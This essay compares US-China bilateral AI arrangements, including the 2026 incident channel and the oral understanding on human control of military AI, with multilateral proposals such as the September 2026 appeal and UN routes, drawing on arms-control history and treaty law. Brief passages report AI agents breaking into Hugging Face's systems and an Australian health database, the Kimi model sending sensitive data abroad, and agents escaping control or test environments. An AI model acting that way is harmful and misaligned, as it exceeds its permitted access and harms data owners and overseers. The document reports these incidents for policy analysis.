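# Joint oversight of dangerous technology by two rival powers, and the demand for a multilateral mandate

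## What joint oversight is, and where a multilateral mandate comes from

Joint oversight of a dangerous technology means that two states together set rules for it, check that both follow them, or respond to breaches. In September 2026 the idea became a subject of dispute over artificial intelligence. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). In the same week, leaders and ministers from 20 other countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN member states to explore a new international institution for the most capable models. Their joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), was published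 on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

The two sides of this dispute disagree about where authority comes from. A bilateral arrangement is an agreement, channel or practice between two states only, whether or not it has legal force. A multilateral mandate is authority that comes from a treaty open to many states, an international organisation or a UN resolution. A state can want both. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece opposing the US-Chinese deal, accepts that a channel between the two capitals may lower the risk of miscalculation, but objects that it leaves out everyone else and verifies nothing. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) treats the deal and the coalition's appeal as separate efforts that might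 eventually come together within the UN's own processes.

### Four functions that two states need not share

Oversight covers four jobs: writing the rules, inspecting, judging and enforcing. Inspectors collect evidence on whether states keep the rules. Judging means deciding whether that evidence amounts to a breach, which is a political decision about as often as a technical one. Enforcement can mean sanctions, cutting off supplies or, as a last resort, force.

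Two rivals have to do only a few of these jobs together, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows. They jointly wrote its limits on missile defences, but each watched the other with its own satellites. A joint commission discussed doubts about compliance but could not rule on them, so each government judged for itself. A government that felt cheated could protest, respond in kind or leave on six months' notice. Judging compliance was the weak point of this arrangement. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that Washington considered a violation. Moscow denied that it was one until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister conceded the point.

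The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides the work differently. The two superpowers drafted most of it, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance. The agency's board of governors decides whether a state is in breach, and the UN Security Council decides how to respond.

The same division can be applied to the proposals of 2026. The institution the 20 countries call for would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once models cross agreed levels of capability. That covers rule-writing and at least part of inspection. Nothing in the appeal would let the institution declare a state in breach or punish it, and the appeal itself is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

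The United States and China have one candidate for a shared rule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries therefore have little shared rule-writing and none of the other three functions.

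### From a hotline to control over others

Arrangements between two rivals also differ in how much they require of each side. A hotline requires the least. The American-Soviet memorandum of June 1963 set up a teleprinter link for use "in time of emergency" but did not oblige either side to send messages on it.

The next level up is notification, under which staying silent is a breach. In the 1971 accidents agreement, the same two governments promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance certain missile launches in the other's direction.

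The difference between a hotline and a duty to report matters for AI. The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. This somewhat overstates how much was settled in 1963. The memorandum left "emergency" undefined, and a list of reportable events came only eight years later. A hotline can therefore be useful without a shared definition, but the two sides can't owe each other reports until they define which events to report.

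The next form of joint oversight is data exchange. Since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January under an agreement not to attack them, but neither inspects the sites on the other's list. Mutual inspection adds that step. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet teams visited each other's bases and counted missiles.

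Joint control over third states, meaning states outside the arrangement that it still affects, is at the top. The two powers decide what these states may do and make them comply. Examples are scarce. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American reconnaissance supported the report, both governments and several Western ones put pressure on South Africa, and no test followed. The two powers applied this pressure in parallel during a single emergency, without a standing arrangement.

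The Kalahari case also shows that states don't have to climb the ladder in order, since it came ten years before the two powers agreed to inspect each other's missile bases. The top rung raises a different legal problem from the first four because it concerns what the two states do to a third party rather than to each other.

Talks and hotlines alone fall short of joint oversight. A duty to notify is the weakest arrangement that includes any rule, and it is debatable whether a rule about sending warnings is a rule about the technology. The US-Chinese arrangement is at or near the bottom of the range. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Sharing testing methods provides less oversight than sharing results, and much less than letting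 the other side run the tests.

### Where a multilateral mandate comes from

When states want authority from "the international community", they may mean any of at least four legal instruments, which differ greatly in whom they bind.

| Source of the mandate | How it comes about | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to all states | States negotiate a text; each then decides whether to join | Only the states that join, usually with a right to withdraw |
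| Statute of an organisation | Founders agree on it; later members accept it on joining | Members, as far as the statute gives the organisation power to decide |
| UN General Assembly resolution | A majority of the members voting, or two thirds on important questions | No state, outside the UN's internal affairs such as its budget; otherwise it is a recommendation |
| UN Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the Charter | Nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member | All UN members, including those that opposed it |

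An organisation's statute often gives it less power than people assume. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed AI institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But joining the IAEA does not open a country's nuclear plants to inspectors. The agency inspects projects it has supported, and needs a further agreement with the state to inspect anything else. India, Israel and Pakistan are all members and have nuclear weapons. An AI agency on the same model would need a state's further consent before inspecting its data centres. The IAEA's statute also lets the parties to a bilateral arrangement ask the agency to apply its safeguards (its system of accounting and inspection) to that arrangement, so two states can write their own rules and have a multilateral agency carry out the inspections.

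General Assembly resolutions are the easiest of the four to get. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 debate, according to UN figures cited by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, so a majority for some text on the subject is plausible. The Assembly can also create bodies, as it did in 2025 with the UN's scientific panel on AI, but it cannot compel a government to let them in.

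The Security Council can compel states to act. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions even when they conflict with another treaty. The Council has also used this power to make general law. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state, whatever treaties it has signed, to pass legislation that keeps nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups.

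France tried to bring AI within the Council's remit on 23 September 2026, when it convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI spreads knowledge that people can use to cause cyber, biological or chemical harm, which would bring it within that remit. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that talks between governments, in the Council or elsewhere, must not gradually become "global governance" of the technology. The meeting was only a briefing, and no permanent member of the Council was among the original signatories of the appeal. A decision would need both the United States and China at least to abstain, so the only mandate that binds unwilling states depends on the two powers that the appeal's supporters most want to bring under it.

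### Why two powers cannot simply bind a third

A treaty between the United States and China capping the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model would bind only those two countries. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state without its consent. For duties, Article 35 requires the third state to accept them expressly and in writing. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, the rule predates the convention and applies as customary international law.

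Great powers have found before that their treaties do not bind states that have not accepted them. The victors of the First World War declared in the Treaty of Versailles that certain customs-free zones along the Swiss border no longer suited current conditions, and France tried to abolish the zones. Switzerland had not signed the treaty. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against France, holding that the clause bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

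A treaty rule can still bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, though this takes widespread practice among states. In the 1960s, the lawyers who drafted the Vienna Convention also considered letting treaties that set up a regime in the general interest, such as those governing international waterways, bind states that did not object, but they left this exception out.

Two powers that want their rules to bind other states therefore need consent or coercion. They can invite others to join the agreement, offer something in return, or go through the Security Council, whose authority every UN member accepted in advance. Article 52 of the convention limits coercion by voiding any treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. A group of developing countries wanted the 1969 conference to void treaties obtained by economic pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference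 adopted only a declaration that condemned such pressure but did not void the resulting treaties.

Export controls fall into that gap. A government that refuses to sell chips imposes no treaty duty on the buyer, although the buyer may not feel much difference. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States did not need a treaty with the host countries to change what data centres there can sell.

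### "Condominium"

In law, a condominium is a territory over which two states share sovereignty. Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, this way from 1906 to 1980, with two police forces and two sets of national courts.

During the Cold War, critics borrowed the word "condominium" to express their suspicion that the United States and the Soviet Union, while still rivals, were settling between themselves matters that concerned everyone. One agreement that prompted this suspicion was the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War of June 1973, in which the two governments promised each other urgent consultations whenever relations between either of them and another country seemed to risk nuclear war. A separate article preserved their obligations to allies, but French leaders still suspected a condominium. China's leaders, who preferred to speak of superpower "hegemony", had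 much the same worry.

They had some grounds for it, because the Soviet Union did want something close to a condominium. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the strategic arms talks, later described a Soviet proposal of July 1970 for joint action, up to joint retaliation, against a third nuclear power that planned or carried out a "provocative" attack. Washington took the target to be China and declined.

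The word is a fair criticism of an arrangement that affects third states without giving them a say, but not of a hotline. The modern terms are "duopoly" and "G2". The Tribune presents the charge as a forecast, saying that talks about strategic stability could grow into an attempt to set rules for everyone. China is now one of the two powers under suspicion. In May 2026 its foreign ministry spokesperson said that, as "two leading AI powers", China and the United States needed to work together to improve the governance of AI for the common welfare of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement gives the two powers the job of improving governance for everyone, which a French diplomat of 1973 would have noticed.

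### What the parties disagree about

Much of the quarrel comes down to three questions on which the historical record has something to offer.

Under the third-state rule, every government may refuse rules that two powers wrote, and many have yet to choose. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were all outside the September appeal and are also outside the US-Chinese channel. The Tribune wants India to use the time to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions and present them as fact. Earlier treaties can help show whether such late amendments are enough to win other states' consent, or whether those states resent the fact that two powers wrote the rules.

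Two rival powers can give each other inspection access, so each has a reason to tolerate the other's inspectors. A third state has nothing comparable to trade, and may regard an American or Chinese inspector as a spy. International inspectors avoid some of that suspicion, but they depend on what governments choose to show and tell them, and the two leading powers may not want an international staff to learn how their best systems work.

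Whether two states can oversee a dangerous technology without the rest depends more on the technology than on law. If the United States and China between them control nearly all the chips and expertise that a dangerous model requires, they can govern it by regulating their own companies and exports, and they don't need other states' consent. If a laboratory in a third country can train such a model on hardware that neither government controls, they need that country's agreement, because under Article 34 a treaty between the two can't bind it without its consent.

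## The case for an arrangement between the two leading powers

People who want Washington and Beijing to settle rules for AI between themselves argue that if companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable models, a deal binding both governments covers most of the risk, whatever the other 191 UN members do. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, which gave the two a short period in which to set limits.

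Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has led the recent AI talks with China, said in an interview that Chinese models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, and warned that they come "without guardrails" and "can be imported anywhere in the world" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He was talking about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Beijing can decide what Chinese laboratories release, so a deal with Beijing addresses this danger more directly than a conference of 193 states would. But it helps only with future releases, because the two governments cannot recall a model that people in other countries have already downloaded.

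### The arithmetic of bargaining

Advocates also expect two parties to agree faster than many. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two governments form one pair, while the 18 members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, formed 153. The 193 members of the UN form 18,528. Many of those pairs may have a dispute to settle before they can sign, which would slow a universal negotiation.

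But states at large conferences negotiate in blocs, which sharply cuts the number of pairs. The Geneva committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned, which makes only three pairs of blocs. The UN's five regional groups make ten. Members of a bloc still have to agree among themselves, which in Geneva adds 10 pairs inside each bloc of five and 28 among the eight non-aligned, for a total of 51, a third of the original 153. If the UN's members split into five groups of nearly equal size, the total is about 3,600, a fifth of 18,528. Even these totals are probably too high, since the Soviet Union's allies did not bargain with it as equals and many governments have no strong view on most clauses.

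The number of parties also explains less about the speed of negotiations than the case for a two-power arrangement suggests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and gave up in January 1962 without a treaty. In July 1963 the same three governments agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The difference was that they left out underground tests, which avoided the argument over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. The United States and the Soviet Union, negotiating alone, later took more than six years to finish their second treaty on strategic arms.

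Two parties can move quickly if they pick a subject they can agree on. The American proposal for an AI alert system fits that pattern. Bessent put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, in talks that left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Secrets and retaliation

An agreement on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability, might require a laboratory to show outsiders how it tests a system or what harm the system can do. Only one foreign government would see this information under a bilateral arrangement, while staff from dozens of countries might see it under an international agency.

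Under a two-power arrangement, each side would share its secrets with only one foreign government, but that government is the rival from whom it most wants to hide them. American officials would probably rather show a model's hacking abilities to Norway than to China. The secrecy argument for limiting the arrangement to two powers works better for knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as a way of getting a model to help make a pathogen. Every extra person who sees such a method adds risk, and the rival's laboratories may well have found it themselves.

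The argument about punishment comes from the theory of repeated games, which the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied to relations between states in 1985. When two states have a deal, the victim of a breach knows who broke it and has a strong reason to respond. In a large group, cheaters are harder to identify, and each member would rather someone else took on the burden of punishing them.

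Whether the deal holds depends on how much each government values the future. Suppose that each government gets 3 in a year when both keep the deal and 1 in a year when neither does, and that a government that cheats secretly gets 5 that year. The other side then finds out, the deal ends, and both get 1 a year from then on. The cheat gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values each year less than half as much as the year before it.

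If the year of cheating is instead worth 20, because it produces a lead in AI that the other side struggles to close, the one-off gain rises to 17 while the yearly loss stays at 2. A government would then keep the deal only if it valued next year at about 90 per cent of this one or more. Many of the people most worried about powerful AI also think that a short lead could be decisive. If they are right, the threat of retaliation deters cheating much less in AI than it did in arms control, and the two sides would need to detect cheating within weeks.

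### What the advocates want

Supporters of a US-Chinese deal propose very different terms. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), who work with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, make one of the most modest proposals. In *Before the first AI crisis*, they want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to tell each other privately how they judged the risks and what each was doing about them. A joint advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare further talks. Even in this well-known case for a two-power deal, the deal is a first stage, since Kissinger and Allison expected a global order for AI in the longer run, possibly with an agency comparable to the IAEA.

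Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, concentrated on weapons in a joint article in *Noema* in December 2020. They drew on unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution about which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how to keep humans in charge of those weapons.

The most ambitious version comes from the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Friedman argued in September 2025 that the two countries should agree on a common mechanism, built into AI systems, that would block actions contrary to law or basic moral norms. Other countries would have to adopt it to trade in AI products with the two. The two countries would thus use the size of their markets to set a rule for everyone, which goes well beyond a bilateral promise of restraint.

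Chinese supporters tend to emphasise the process more. Ten days after the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and welcomed the move towards "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun similarly described the dialogue with Washington as "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all". In the same answer, he asked for the UN to have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

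Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants the opposite. In a post on X that Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he gave the same warning against global governance as he did in the Security Council. The two governments have therefore agreed to talk but disagree about the purpose of the talks. This disagreement does not harm a hotline, but it would matter a good deal if they tried to write rules for other states to adopt later.

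Some advocates of US-Chinese cooperation want it to expand to other countries. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council on 23 September that "no nation can manage this alone". According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Systems for governments to verify each other's commitments would come next, followed by a global alert system. The American proposal to China resembles that alert system, but with only two members.

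### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government offered the other any way to check this. The affirmation is narrower than the later understanding on military AI but much better documented, since both governments included it in matching terms in their written summaries of the meeting.

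The subject came up again at presidential level when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Guo Jiakun confirmed the following week that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that a formal dialogue would follow, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, described the new channels for consultation in its introduction as having "uncertain promise".

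Substantive talks came in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Brown, they discussed AI agents that escape control and the danger that non-state groups could use the technology for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought Beijing had only recently grasped the risks of its own open models, and he pointed to an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language and reveals little. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg notes, but that is true only if the earlier talks in Geneva are left out.

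Trump's public position that week made an agreement look unlikely. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Kelly and colleagues wrote the next day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel.

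The Chinese government published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which match on nearly all the substance. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. In the American text the two countries have "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agree to establish it. Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", a date Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) repeats.

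The two sides differed more openly over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. When asked about the difference, Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, a reply that stops short of adopting the term. The difference matters because the two sides must also agree on what counts as an incident involving the technology.

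### Shenzhen and after

The September announcement settled that there would be a channel but left open how it would work. A week later, by Brown's account, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought that Beijing would accept. In a New York speech on 10 November, carried by The Straits Times, he again said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He argued that two nations could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

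Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to China's official summary, which CNA quotes in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The summary also announced a joint "action plan" on a stable relationship between the countries. The White House had not yet published a summary when CNA's analysis appeared.

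On American television the next day, Bessent gave two different limits when describing the unwritten understanding on military AI. In a single sentence, quoted by Reuters in a report that AsiaOne carried, he said the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first limit would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, a question Bessent did not address.

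The Chinese account contains no military commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints Xinhua's version next to Bessent's. In Xinhua's version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. The accounts are compatible, since military AI is one kind of AI, but a Chinese official could deny promising anything about weapons without departing from the published record. The missing limits also matter on the battlefield. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on what the machine recommends.

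On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Nobody in his administration explained what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews had run the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are consistent if Trump objects to rules from an international body but not to rules in general.

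As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly confirmed that the incident channel was open or had been tested, or said which offices would answer it. It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate session. In September, the Korea Times guessed that "next exchange" referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, that meeting fulfilled the promise, and specialists from the two sides did not have to meet.

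### When nobody has defined an "incident"

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the most practical objection within hours of the announcement, which was that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan found no definition in the White House fact sheet. The original American proposal did limit the system to incidents that threaten national security, which narrows the range a little but leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify.

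Governments have created workable reporting duties with loose definitions before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a country to report an accident when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The drafters defined a reportable accident by its effect on other countries rather than listing every kind of reactor failure, and they left the first judgement to the country where the accident happened.

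Two cases from 2026 show how such a test would work for AI. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the attacker and the victim were both American, a test based on cross-border harm might not have required Washington to tell Beijing anything, while a test based on loss of control would have. In the Kimi case, data did cross a border, but China lost the data and the model was also Chinese, so China would have been warning the United States about its own embarrassment. The two governments would have to choose between these tests, and they could reasonably start with the one that covers fewer cases.

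Agreeing on what counts as an incident would not ensure that either government answered the other's calls, and the record between the United States and China is poor. They agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both sides knew in each case that an incident had happened. China's leaders seem to have wanted to settle their own position first, or to show displeasure by staying silent.

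That history gives some support to Kelly and colleagues' case for regular contact. Officials who speak every month about minor failures have a routine to fall back on, and each call carries less political risk. They could also learn from experience which events are worth reporting.

A government that reports an AI accident also reveals what its systems can do, and neither a definition nor practice removes this difficulty. If the United States honestly warned China about an agent that had escaped its test environment, China would learn how capable the agent was. Each side will be tempted to report late and say little, especially when the accident involves its best model.

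### How far short of joint oversight

Arrangements between the two powers can range from a hotline, through notification, data exchange and mutual inspection, to control over third states. The steps taken so far are toward the lower end of that range.

| Step | Form | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | In both governments' written summaries | A shared rule that neither side can check |
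| Dialogue on AI, May and September 2026 | In written accounts from both governments | Talks, below the first rung |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments wrote that they had agreed to set it up | A hotline, once it works |
| Notification process, September and October 2026 | An American proposal | Second rung, if it becomes a duty |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Bessent's stated expectation | Below data exchange, since it covers methods and not results |
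| Humans in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent's account of an oral understanding | A possible rule that neither side can check |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remark to reporters | Nothing yet to place |

The nuclear statement comes closest to joint oversight, because it is a rule that both governments put in writing. But it covers a decision that neither seems to have wanted to hand to a machine, and it doesn't limit how anyone trains or releases a model. The two countries have not agreed on any rule for the systems that most worry the advocates. The advantages claimed for a two-power deal, such as quick bargaining and credible retaliation, therefore apply to an agreement that doesn't exist yet. The claim that two powers can bargain quickly has had a modest test. The two sides went from an American proposal to a published agreement in under a week, but then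 spent at least two months without announcing how the channel would work.

Politics in both capitals may slow them further. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom to talk to. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expects a more combative relationship once the new Congress convenes in January. No treaty backs the understanding between the two presidents, so it could lapse if either loses interest.

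The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. American planners had treated the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents since at least July, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). There was some late doubt about who would attend. In the Polish report *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* (RMF24), Trump promised only that China would be represented in some way. By 5 December he had announced that Xi would attend, according to *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (Interfax, 2026).

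AI will have to share the agenda there with trade, because the presidents still have to finish a deal on tariffs and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. A small result would be to name an office at each end of the incident channel and set a date for a first test, which both governments could announce without conceding anything. A written list of events that each must report would be a bigger result, since it would make using the channel an obligation.

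## The case for authority granted by all states

The other 191 members of the UN will not hear what the United States and China report through their incident channel. Many of those governments want authority over the most capable models to come from all states. They argue that people whom a technology can harm should have a say in it, and that a rule needs the consent of the states it binds. They also argue that the two leading powers will write rules that preserve their lead, and that either party can end a two-party deal. Each reason has some merit, but not all of them support creating a new international body.

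### What the September appeal asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Støre gathered support partly by text message. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied "of course" within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

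The official text, on the website of the President of Finland, contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution.

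"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because only a government can make a test mandatory. The signatories did not promise to require such tests in their own laws.

Twenty-two people signed the appeal at its launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.) Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American government signed. The appeal stayed open, and more than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's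 *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

France is not on the launch list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called its absence particularly visible but warned against reading it as opposition. The warning was sensible, because France convened a Security Council meeting on AI two days later and in November published its own declaration, which cites the September appeal as groundwork.

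UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he urged member states to explore the new institution, in almost the same words as the signatories. He has no power to create it, and his term ends on 31 December.

The General Assembly's interest in AI is recent. The NYU Center on International Cooperation noted that 128 delegations raised it in September 2026, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. The count measures attention to AI rather than support for any particular plan. Donald Trump, for example, used his speech to reject any "globalist scheme" to control it.

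### A say for those who bear the risk

On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had no say in how the American company tested or supervised that agent. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that his country had signed the appeal because AI risks "cross borders", so safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, adds that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens unless they cooperate with others.

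It is harder to decide how much of a say this gives them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect deserves a vote, nearly everyone deserves a vote on nearly everything. A Kenyan farmer would then deserve a vote on each large training run in Texas.

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission proposed a more modest answer in its draft articles on activities that risk serious harm across borders, such as building a chemical plant beside a shared river. The host state should assess the risk, then notify and consult the states likely to be affected. If they can't agree, the host may go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account. The articles never became a treaty, but they show what governments' own legal advisers thought reasonable.

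By that standard Australia could claim a warning, an explanation and a hearing, but no veto. The American-Chinese channel gives it none of these. A system of incident reports open to all governments would provide at least the warning, and would not require a new agency. The argument from risk therefore supports the appeal's request for shared incident reports better than its request for a new institution.

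### Consent protects the two powers as well

A treaty cannot bind a third state without its consent. This rule is an objection to Thomas Friedman's plan, under which the United States and China would try to set terms for everyone else, but not to the two countries regulating their own laboratories.

The principle that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it also protects the United States and China from rules made by others. If 191 other governments signed a convention on AI, it would put no duty on either country. Consent therefore doesn't settle whether two states or all of them should write the rules, because in both cases the rules would bind only the states that join.

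Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a form of treaty designed for this problem. He asked the General Assembly to consider "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the UN's approach to climate change, according to The Irish Times. In a framework convention, states first agree on aims, regular meetings and a secretariat. They negotiate the more burdensome limits later, in protocols that each state may join or refuse.

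Negotiators used this method for the 1992 climate convention. They finished in about 15 months, and nearly every state joined, largely because the convention contained no binding cuts in emissions. The first binding cuts came with the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force in 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no target under it. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of the convention itself.

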